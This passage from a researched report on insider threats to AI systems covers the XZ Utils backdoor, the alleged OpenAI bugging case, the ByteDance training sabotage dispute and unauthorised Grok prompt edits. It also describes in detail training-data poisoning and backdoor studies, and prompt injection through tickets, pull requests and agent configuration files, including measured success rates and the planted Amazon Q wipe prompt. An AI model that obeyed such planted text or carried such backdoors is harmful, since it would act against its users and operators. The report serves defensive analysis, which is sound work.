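A single mistake is weak evidence of sabotage when saboteurs are rare. Suppose that honest clerks make a mistake on 1% of forms, that saboteurs make one on 3%, and that one clerk in a thousand is a saboteur. A mistake on a given form raises the probability that the clerk is a saboteur from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If the clerk makes six mistakes in 200 forms, which matches the saboteurs' rate, the probability rises to about 1.4%, so an employer who dismissed every such clerk would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

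The pattern of errors can be more informative than their number. Honest mistakes in an accounts office should favour the company about as often as they favour anyone else, so a long run of mistakes that all benefit one supplier needs explaining. Checking for such patterns helps against fraud, but much less against someone who merely wants things to go badly, because ordinary incompetence has the same effect.

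The manual gives recommendations but doesn't measure how much the method achieved or how often occupiers caught people using it. It was also written for countries where many workers hated the people they worked for. Saboteurs are presumably much rarer in an ordinary company, so any given mistake there is even weaker evidence of intent.

### XZ Utils and the helpful contributor

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful changes. During 2022 people nobody in the project seemed to know complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby, that his mental health had limited what he could do, and that Jia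 Tan might take a larger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and was soon publishing releases, which is the kind of access a privileged insider has at a company.

Two releases of the compression software XZ Utils, in February and March 2024, contained a back door. On certain Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. The harmful code was inside files presented as test data, where unreadable content is normal. The code that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

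A separate, much smaller change by Jia Tan left a stray full stop in a short test program. During installation, the program checked whether the computer supported a security feature that restricts what the compression tools can do. The full stop made the test always fail, so software built by that method went without the protection. A reviewer who spotted the full stop would probably have taken it for a typing error and deleted it.

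Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the back door while running speed tests on a preliminary version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He also remembered odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first of the two releases. By then the back door had reached mainly test versions of Linux, not the stable versions that most companies run.

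Other people had seen some of the same symptoms. Richard Jones, who works on the Fedora version of Linux, said afterwards that he had been in contact with Jia Tan for weeks about including the new release, and that they had worked together to fix memory warnings that turned out to be caused by the back door. Jones took Jia Tan for a colleague who was helping to fix a bug. Freund had no such relationship to rely on, and he had a measurement he wanted to explain. He might not have looked if the back door had run half a second faster, and he said that the discovery had depended on a good deal of coincidence.

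The public doesn't know who was behind the attack. Jia Tan may have been one person or several. The patience and technical quality of the work led many security researchers to suspect a government, but a skilled criminal group could also be patient. Most of the time stamps on Jia Tan's changes fit East Asia and a few fit Eastern Europe or the Middle East, but anyone can set a computer to a false time zone. Many researchers think the people who pressed Collin to share the work were Jia Tan under other names, but this is also unclear.

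Vetting would have had trouble catching Jia Tan, because a check in 2023 would have found more than a year of competent, mostly harmless work, just as a check of Montes's record found awards. A long record of good work shows ability and persistence, which an attacker with a long-term plan also needs.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The case is before a federal court in San Francisco, and the allegations are unproven. According to the complaint, staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30, two days after someone installed it.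 The complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room and that cameras recorded him near it on several earlier dates. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting.

Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the court documents also describe queries to an AI agent that OpenAI's employees use for everyday work. About six weeks beforehand, Alfozan allegedly asked the agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) adds that, according to the authorities, he asked AI chatbots about building addresses and company leaders' calendars.

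If the allegations are true, these queries resembled Montes's searches more than Hanssen's, since each had an innocent explanation and only the combination looked strange. An employee booking a room, for example, might ask how many people it holds. Without an agent, a person might have had to ask several human assistants for the same information, and one of them could have wondered why. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether the queries had alerted the company before it found the recorder.

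OpenAI's account begins with the recorder, and the company said it used its models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it. It also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. Nothing in the charge suggests that he altered anything or deceived the agent, so the case is relevant to how an insider might gather information, not to sabotage.

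The evidence that he was working for someone else is the most disputed part of the case. In October, prosecutors seeking to detain him before trial cited frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also cited an offer by the Saudi consulate to help fund his bail, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), summarising a WIRED report. The judge found a significant flight risk and kept him in custody, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. The messages and the bail offer are consistent with either a spy or a well-connected engineer whose government wanted him back.

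The November filings left the question open. The defence asked for his release and wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that the motion assumed, without support, that their investigation was over. They also said that his personal computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may include discussion of trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a summary of CNBC's report. If that is right, the recording began well before the date OpenAI believes the discovered device was installed.

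On November 24 the judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that they would press the request in court on December 3. His lawyer says he is complying with the conditions of his release and is not a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on January 20. Because the charge concerns only the interception of conversations, a jury could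 convict or acquit him without deciding whether he was working for anyone else.

### Need-to-know, marked copies and unexplained losses

Intelligence agencies had rules to guard against people like Hanssen long before they caught him. The oldest is need-to-know, which requires a person to have both a security clearance and a work reason to see a given secret. Agencies apply this rule through compartments, each with a list of the people who may see material on a subject. The list limits what any one spy can take, and investigators can later use it to identify possible suspects.

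The FBI had no list of who knew about its two most important sources in the KGB when it learned, in late 1986, that the Soviets had arrested them. A six-person task force tried to work out who in the FBI had known, but could not, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, because document controls were poor and staff had ignored need-to-know. The FBI therefore investigated none of the employees who had known of the sources. In September 1987 the task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, though it had not established how the Soviets found out. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen had given the Soviets both names in October 1985, a few months after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had done the same.

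Restrictions on files do not stop people from talking. Stars and Stripes (2022) recounts that the chief of the FBI's Cuba unit described the secret investigation of Montes to Hanssen, a veteran colleague he had known for years.

Need-to-know rules also do little against someone like Montes, whose handlers wanted information on the subjects she already worked on. The rules slow work down, too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, months after Hanssen's arrest, senior FBI officials lifted many of the access limits on the case system, apparently because they were delaying investigators. The officials barely involved the branch responsible for security, according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002). Companies similarly trade security for speed when they give an AI agent broad access to finish its work. After the OpenAI arrest, researchers called for AI companies to restrict employees' access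 to sensitive information more tightly, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

Marked copies help show whose copy of a document has leaked. In the simplest version, each copy has a number, and a register shows who holds it. Hanssen removed numbered Top Secret documents and nobody noticed, so the numbers were of little use without someone to check them against the register. In a subtler version, the wording differs slightly from copy to copy, so a leaked passage points to the person who received that copy. Two possible phrasings at each of ten places in a text give 1,024 distinct copies.

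Montes would have defeated both versions, because she took no copies and passed on the substance in her own words. A factual difference between copies, such as a different meeting date in each, would survive retelling, but most readers would then have a false date. This is close to using a decoy, and in a company where agents act on documents, the false date could itself cause damage. Marked copies also reveal only who leaked a document, so an organisation needs a record of edits to find out who altered one.

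The remaining practice is to start with an unexplained outcome and work backwards to who could have caused it. This is suited to catching careful insiders because it doesn't depend on anyone having behaved suspiciously. In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and FBI lost nearly every significant source they had against the Soviet Union, yet the FBI made no sustained effort in those years to find out why. A joint inquiry in the early 1990s, with more staff and more attention from senior managers, was part of an effort that led to the prosecution of Ames and several other spies.

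The same approach then went badly wrong in the search for the remaining spy. Investigators assumed early on that he worked at the CIA, and pursued an innocent officer there for years. They had information suggesting that the spy might be an FBI employee, but the FBI did not investigate any of its own people until late 2000, when it received information identifying Hanssen. An unexplained loss can show that something is wrong, but investigators still have to be willing to suspect their own colleagues.

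After the Hanssen case, the FBI set up a permanent unit in May 2002 to investigate possible spies in its own ranks and began checking the finances of selected employees, according to Nextgov's *FBI outlines security upgrades* (2003). The inspector general had also found that the FBI had no central place to collect worrying reports about an agent. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and no procedure required him to pass it on.

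Freund traced the cause of a slow login much faster than the FBI identified Hanssen, partly because he could reproduce the fault at will and take the software apart. The FBI could not rerun the loss of a source. A company that finds a wrong setting in its payments service is closer to Freund's position, if it has kept the version of the page its agent read.

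## How have insiders tampered with AI systems, and how little access does it take?

Ordinary staff at an AI company work on the code that trains a model, the data it learns from and its standing instructions. A change to any of these can alter how the model behaves for every user. Insiders have interfered with training or rewritten instructions in a handful of public cases. The best evidence on data tampering comes from experiments.

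### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed its intern Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University. In an internal memo that November, the company alleged that he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that he had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt model training for a research project. It sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training* reports that Tian denied the allegation and said another intern was responsible.

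Social media posts had already claimed greater damage, involving 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train models) and losses that could reach $10 million or more. They also said the intern sat through meetings about the trouble "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance called the figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, reports both the posts and the denial, but the full headline gives the $10 million as fact. The lawsuit is a better guide to the scale, because a company may play down a loss in public but has no reason to do so when asking a court for compensation. ByteDance asked for about a ninth of the rumoured sum. According to TechNode, legal experts thought the claim matched direct losses such as wasted computing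 power.

The court awarded much less, finding that Tian had broken his contract and ordering him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's reading of the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The ruling is civil and does not make Tian guilty of a crime.

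Tian now admits part of what he once denied. On a podcast that month, he said a new intern had been stopping other people's jobs and the team's leaders had done nothing, so he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs. He said he used it about five times in about ten days. He rejects the word "poisoning" but accepts that he should face consequences for his mistake, according to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026).

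Less than a day after the podcast came out, five named former colleagues published a very different account. They allege that the sabotage began in March 2024, affected two projects and ended on July 30, when they caught him doing it. They describe corrupted input files, altered training software that made a model learn badly while its logs looked normal, and rare stoppages that resembled hardware faults. The team worked in shifts for months to find the cause, according to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026).

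If this account is right, the sabotage followed the principle of the wartime sabotage manual, because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons and a few more failures would not stand out. One alleged change also made runs impossible to repeat exactly, so the team would have lacked the kind of repeatable fault that helped Andres Freund trace the XZ Utils back door.

The colleagues are parties to the dispute, and Tian had not answered their detailed allegations by mid-October. iFeng checked the backgrounds of three witnesses and found that all had been ByteDance interns and two were joint first authors of one of the affected projects. This is good evidence that they were there, but it doesn't establish that Tian caused every fault they describe. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) points to two weaknesses in Tian's explanation. The first project allegedly affected used fewer than 100 GPUs, so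 nobody was monopolising the computers then. Also, sabotage that leaves a job running uselessly doesn't free any GPUs for anyone else.

Both versions imply that Tian needed little access. In his version, he could stop a colleague's training jobs as an intern. In his colleagues' version, he could also change files on the group's shared server and software its training runs relied on. Either way, he would count as a low-privilege insider with respect to anything ByteDance shipped.

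Similar conduct has led to one criminal conviction. A court convicted an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang, who worked in a company's department for AI-made short dramas, of damaging a computer information system. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls it Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered about 204,000 yuan in compensation to the employer, less than half the award against Tian.

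### Editing Grok's standing instructions

A chatbot's operator usually writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the chatbot's software places before the user's messages. A model does not by itself retain anything between conversations, so the software supplies the prompt each time from the same master copy. Anyone who edits that copy therefore changes what the model reads in every later conversation. The edit requires no retraining or knowledge of machine learning, and it can take effect or be removed within minutes.

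xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported two unauthorised edits of this kind to its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users noticed a new line in the system prompt that told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change in the belief that it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin also remarked that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", which does not explain why one person could change the prompt alone.

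The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. It changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users soon found Grok bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". According to VentureBeat, the company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers.

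xAI has not said how many people could edit the prompt or how someone got past the review. Its promise suggests that the review was a step employees were supposed to follow, not one the software forced on them. CERT found the same weakness in some of its early cases.

Users noticed the May edit quickly because it changed Grok's answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had changed only answers about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen anything odd, and those who did might have blamed the model's training. The February edit was narrower, and users identified it by reading the prompt. Publishing prompts is therefore a sensible remedy, though readers must trust that the chatbot receives the same text that is published.

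The evidence about who was responsible is thin. It comes from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming an individual and named nobody in either case. VentureBeat noted that the May edit could have been a political stunt, an employee's protest or a failed experiment, and that Musk had amplified similar claims about South Africa. Grok's replies to users attributed the edit to a rogue employee, but a chatbot has no source for this beyond the text it was given. By xAI's account, the February edit was not malicious, so it shows how easily an insider could change the prompt but little about insiders' motives.

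### How many documents does it take?

Changing what a model learns is slower than editing its prompt, but the result is harder to see. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. To create one, an attacker adds documents to the training data that link the trigger to the behaviour. (A planted fact, by contrast, needs no training to take effect.)

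Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens (word fragments) of data per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count three times, producing 72 models.

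Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a noticeable effect. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably work on any model.

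The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold, but the effect changed little. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean data.

The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because it is easy to measure without further training, and it is also nearly harmless. In a smaller experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and found that more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its summary that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document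 into the training data.

That difficulty is much smaller for an insider who helps prepare the data. It is smaller still in fine-tuning (post-training on selected examples), because developers mostly use private datasets that outsiders can't reach. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that taught them to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

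Poisoning a model can take very few examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, which one person could write in an afternoon. The resulting models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused almost all the others.

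### From gibberish to commands

The 250-document study left open whether planted text would survive the filtering that developers apply to web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much would survive, and concludes that an attacker could feasibly poison training data through public discussion features on other people's websites. An outsider may therefore need only the ability to post a comment.

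In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, even after normal post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a request as a success if any attempt included the harmful command.

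When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of the requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in material such as a ticket or chat message, the largest agent produced it for 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only performance would have missed the poisoning.

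This result and the earlier one do not together show that 250 documents can take over an agent, because the 0.1% share came to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times as many as in the earlier study, the largest agent produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, and they did not test the more effective file-path trigger at such low levels. The success rate rose with model size, which is worrying, but the largest model they tested is tiny by commercial standards.

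### Access, visibility and blame

The table sets the public cases beside the experiments. The access listed for the experiments is what an attacker would need in practice.

| Case | Access needed | How visible the effect is | Ease of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Ability to stop a colleague's jobs and, according to former colleagues, to change shared files and software | Failed or stalled training, easily mistaken for ordinary faults | Difficult: he first denied it, then admitted part, and the rest is in dispute |
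| Beijing conviction, 2026 | Not reported, but the engineer worked for the company | Not reported | Settled by a criminal court |
| Grok, February 2025 | Ability to change the live prompt alone | Users could read the new line | Easy for xAI, which identified but did not name the employee |
| Grok, May 2025 | Ability to get around the review of prompt changes | Obvious from off-topic replies | xAI named nobody |
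| Poisoned web text (Souly and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | Ability to publish text that a developer collects | None until the trigger appears | Probably very difficult |
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples (Souly and colleagues) | Ability to add to a private dataset | None until the trigger appears | Depends on records of who added each example |

Editing a prompt gives an attacker the widest reach for the least effort, but the effect is visible and quick to fix, and a company that records its prompt changes should be able to see which account made them. By contrast, a backdoor planted in training data may take months to reach users, because the developer must first train and release a model, and the attacker cannot be sure that it will work. By the time someone discovers the backdoor, the person who added the data may have left, as the programmer in CERT's two-line case had.

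One attacker can poison the training data and leave someone else to activate the backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a foreign intelligence service has poisoned a widely used coding agent and has insiders at many of the companies that use it. To activate the backdoor at one of these companies, an insider would only have to put the trigger into a file that the agent reads, such as a wiki page that an intern can edit.

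### Does tampering get less attention than theft?

In a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI developers and governments neglect tampering. They start from the three traditional aims of information security: confidentiality (keeping secrets secret, the aim at stake in the recorder allegedly planted at OpenAI), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to systems) and availability (keeping systems running). Companies protect availability because outages cost them money. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but there is no equivalent framework for integrity.

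They divide threats to integrity into *sabotage*, which makes a model worse, and *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. They rank governments as the most likely attackers and rate insiders as "moderately likely", because legal penalties deter insiders but access and inside knowledge help them. They worry about senior executives, who can override controls, and junior engineers, who handle data and training directly. They also suspect that developers check post-training data less carefully than web text, because developers expect strangers to attack the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

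The argument that tampering has been neglected is persuasive about guidance, since the lack of a framework is easy to verify. It doesn't establish that tampering does more harm than theft or happens more often. The report's main example of a real attack involves an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. He put text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safety rules. He then co-wrote an account of the attack.

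The known insider cases also don't match the priorities of Banerjee and Aarne's report, which concentrates on poisoned data. They call interference with training infrastructure "quite plausible" but leave it out of scope, though it is roughly what ByteDance accused Tian of. They cover malicious system prompts only in a footnote and a recommendation that operators prove which prompt is running. So far, insiders have used cruder methods than the ones that most concern Banerjee and Aarne. The two also consider sabotage relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance, but if Tian's former colleagues are right, an experienced team watching its own training runs needed more than four months to detect it.

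The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare because, as with the older insider cases, some tampering is hard to notice. People notice a chatbot that changes the subject but can easily miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered. But the shortage isn't evidence for the threat either. If finding no cases raised the estimate just as finding cases does, no finding could lower it. The argument for guarding against subversion therefore has to depend on the experiments, which show that it is possible in small models but not how well it would work in large ones. The argument for protecting prompts and training code is stronger, because insiders have already changed them.

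Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a training dataset and any release of a model. The same rule for prompts would have stopped the February edit to Grok. By May, xAI had a review process and someone got around it, so the system that holds the prompt has to block an edit until a second person approves it. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Requiring a second approval for prompt edits would be among the measures that slow work least, because the prompt is only a few lines of text, even though every user's conversation depends on it.

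## How can one person's text direct another person's agent?

A person can plant an instruction by writing it in a place that many people can edit, where a colleague's agent fetches it during ordinary work. This requires much less access than the edit to Grok's standing instructions, which needed access to the master copy.

### From a ticket to an action

An intern could file a ticket about a failing test and include a paragraph addressed to any AI agent that reads it. If a release engineer later asks her agent to sort the open tickets, the agent fetches the intern's ticket using her login. Its software then adds the ticket's text to the model's input, alongside the company's standing instructions and the engineer's request.

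The attack works only if the model follows instructions in the ticket. A well-written database program has separate channels for commands and values, so a customer who types a command into the name field just gets a strange name. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show which parts came from the operator, the user or a fetched document. Developers train models to give the operator and the user more weight, but this learned tendency can fail. The model also can't ignore the ticket's text, because it has to understand the text to sort the ticket.

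If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it generates a tool request, perhaps to read a file or post a comment. The agent's software sends the request to the service with the engineer's credentials. As with Hardy's compiler, the service checks only whether the engineer has permission. She does, so the action goes through.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a July 2026 finding in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service that companies use to manage tickets, code and releases. Text hidden in a pull request (a proposed code change with a written description) could lead a reviewer's coding agent to fetch sensitive data with the reviewer's permissions. The product had a safeguard against such text, but one of its tools lacked it. Microsoft found a comparable problem in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. The action could strip secrets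 from the environment where the agent ran shell commands, but text in issues, pull requests and comments could still lead the agent to expose them. An agent with many tools needs the same protection on each one.

The log may then point to the wrong person. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, the British environment department's guidance on connecting agents to Azure DevOps, warns that someone could hide instructions in a bug report. It also warns that the log records an agent's actions under the human user's name. An investigator would therefore start with the reviewer. Someone who plants an instruction can get this effect without using anyone else's account, whereas the programmer in CERT's two-line case had to use his boss's computer.

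### Attacks on automated code reviewers

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) measured how often planted instructions work against agents that run automatically whenever someone opens a pull request or an issue (a ticket) on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

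This team ran agents' real tools, which earlier tests had mostly imitated. For each trial, their software created a temporary repository, installed a workflow, submitted the malicious text, checked what the agent had done and deleted the repository. For attacks meant to make a review miss a flaw, a second model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict themselves. They tried 11 attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each pairing of attack and model they tested five times, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

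Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. The results by model show how much an attack's success depends on where the attacker puts the text, which can be either the description of a pull request or issue, or a configuration file in which a project's owners describe their conventions for coding agents. The agent looks for this file by name and treats its contents as instructions from the operator. When a workflow fetches a proposed change for review, it also fetches any configuration file that the change includes, so someone whose change has not been approved can write standing instructions for the agent that will review it.

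The table shows how many attacks succeeded for each model in Isbarov and colleagues' results. It leaves out two attempts on Cline's agent and attacks that only run up the owner's bill.

| Model | Text in a description | Text in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
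| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in a description, but seven followed the instructions in both configuration files. When the team gave those seven models the same text by both routes, it worked in the file but failed in the description in 10 of 14 comparisons. The exact wording seems to matter less than where the text appears. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten model-written paraphrases of each of two attacks. All 20 worked from the file, but none worked from the description.

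Some of the attacks stole credentials by planting text that made the agent look up a secret held by the workflow and include it in its review comment, where the attacker could read it. The more worrying attack for a company's pipeline targeted the agent's judgement. A pull request added a security module with one weak comparison, which would let an attacker work out a secret by timing the program's replies. The configuration file listed this kind of code as outside the reviewing agent's scope. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but left it out when the file was present, so the only sign of the attack was a missing warning, as with the IT manager's silenced security notice.

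These results also cast doubt on safety figures from simulations. The team ran comparable attacks through three established simulated tests and compared the verdicts with live outcomes in 69 matched cases, of which 14 had succeeded in reality. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed 10 of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed them all. A simulated terminal contains no real credential to steal, so the attack appears to fail even when the model obeys. (Isbarov and colleagues note that nobody designed these tests to imitate a build system.)

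The team tested several defences against nine of the attacks and on five legitimate review tasks. A one-line setting that keeps the workflow from saving its access token to disk blocked three attacks with no drawback. Adding tighter limits on the agent's tools and removing all Markdown files, the format of the configuration files, left only two attacks working but broke one legitimate task. Restricting the agent to giving advice stopped it from merging code itself, but all nine attacks still worked because the misleading review still appeared. A filter that ran the agent only for trusted authors blocked all nine attacks but also broke one legitimate task.

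A maintainer could instead approve each run before the agent starts. Isbarov and colleagues left this option out of the comparison because the service would no longer be fully automatic. They add that approving a run restores the whole risk, since approval does not change the text the agent then reads.

### The prompt that Amazon shipped

A configuration file steers the agents that work on one project, while a prompt inside the agent's own software can reach everyone who installs it. In July 2025 an outsider added such a prompt to Amazon Q, a coding assistant for a popular code editor, and Amazon released the altered version to the public. The prompt was an instruction to the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's AI "security theater", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding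 Agent*.

The prompt did no damage because a syntax error kept the attacker's code from running, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). AWS found that an access token in its build system had broader rights than it should have, and the attacker used it to commit code to the extension's public repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and issued a new version.

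The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* attributes the attack to "a simple pull request", which makes it sound as if a reviewer carelessly accepted a stranger's contribution. AWS's account is probably the better guide to what failed, because it is more specific and unflattering to the company. Both accounts could be true if the attacker used a pull request to get the token. Either way, the attacker went from having a stranger's rights to having those of a developer who can put code into a release.

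Tom's Hardware reports that the prompt was removed and the rules for managing contributions were changed on July 18, five days after the attacker added the prompt. No control had stopped the prompt before release, although a paragraph of plain English about deleting files is much easier to spot than the stray full stop in XZ Utils.

Unlike the attacks on code reviewers, this incident would not have required the model to treat data as a command, because the prompt arrived as part of the product. Amazon Q has also had the more usual weakness. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to a security blog's posts about instructions planted in files that its coding tools might read. AWS said the attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file, but some of the commands involved could run without a person's confirmation, and invisible characters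 could disguise them. Programmers routinely open unfamiliar files, so these conditions offer little protection.

### What a stranger could do by opening an issue

Isbarov and colleagues tested workflows that anyone can inspect. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) covers two commercial agent products whose code is private. It describes two sets of attacks, one on each product, that a team at IBM Research carried out with permission in 2025.

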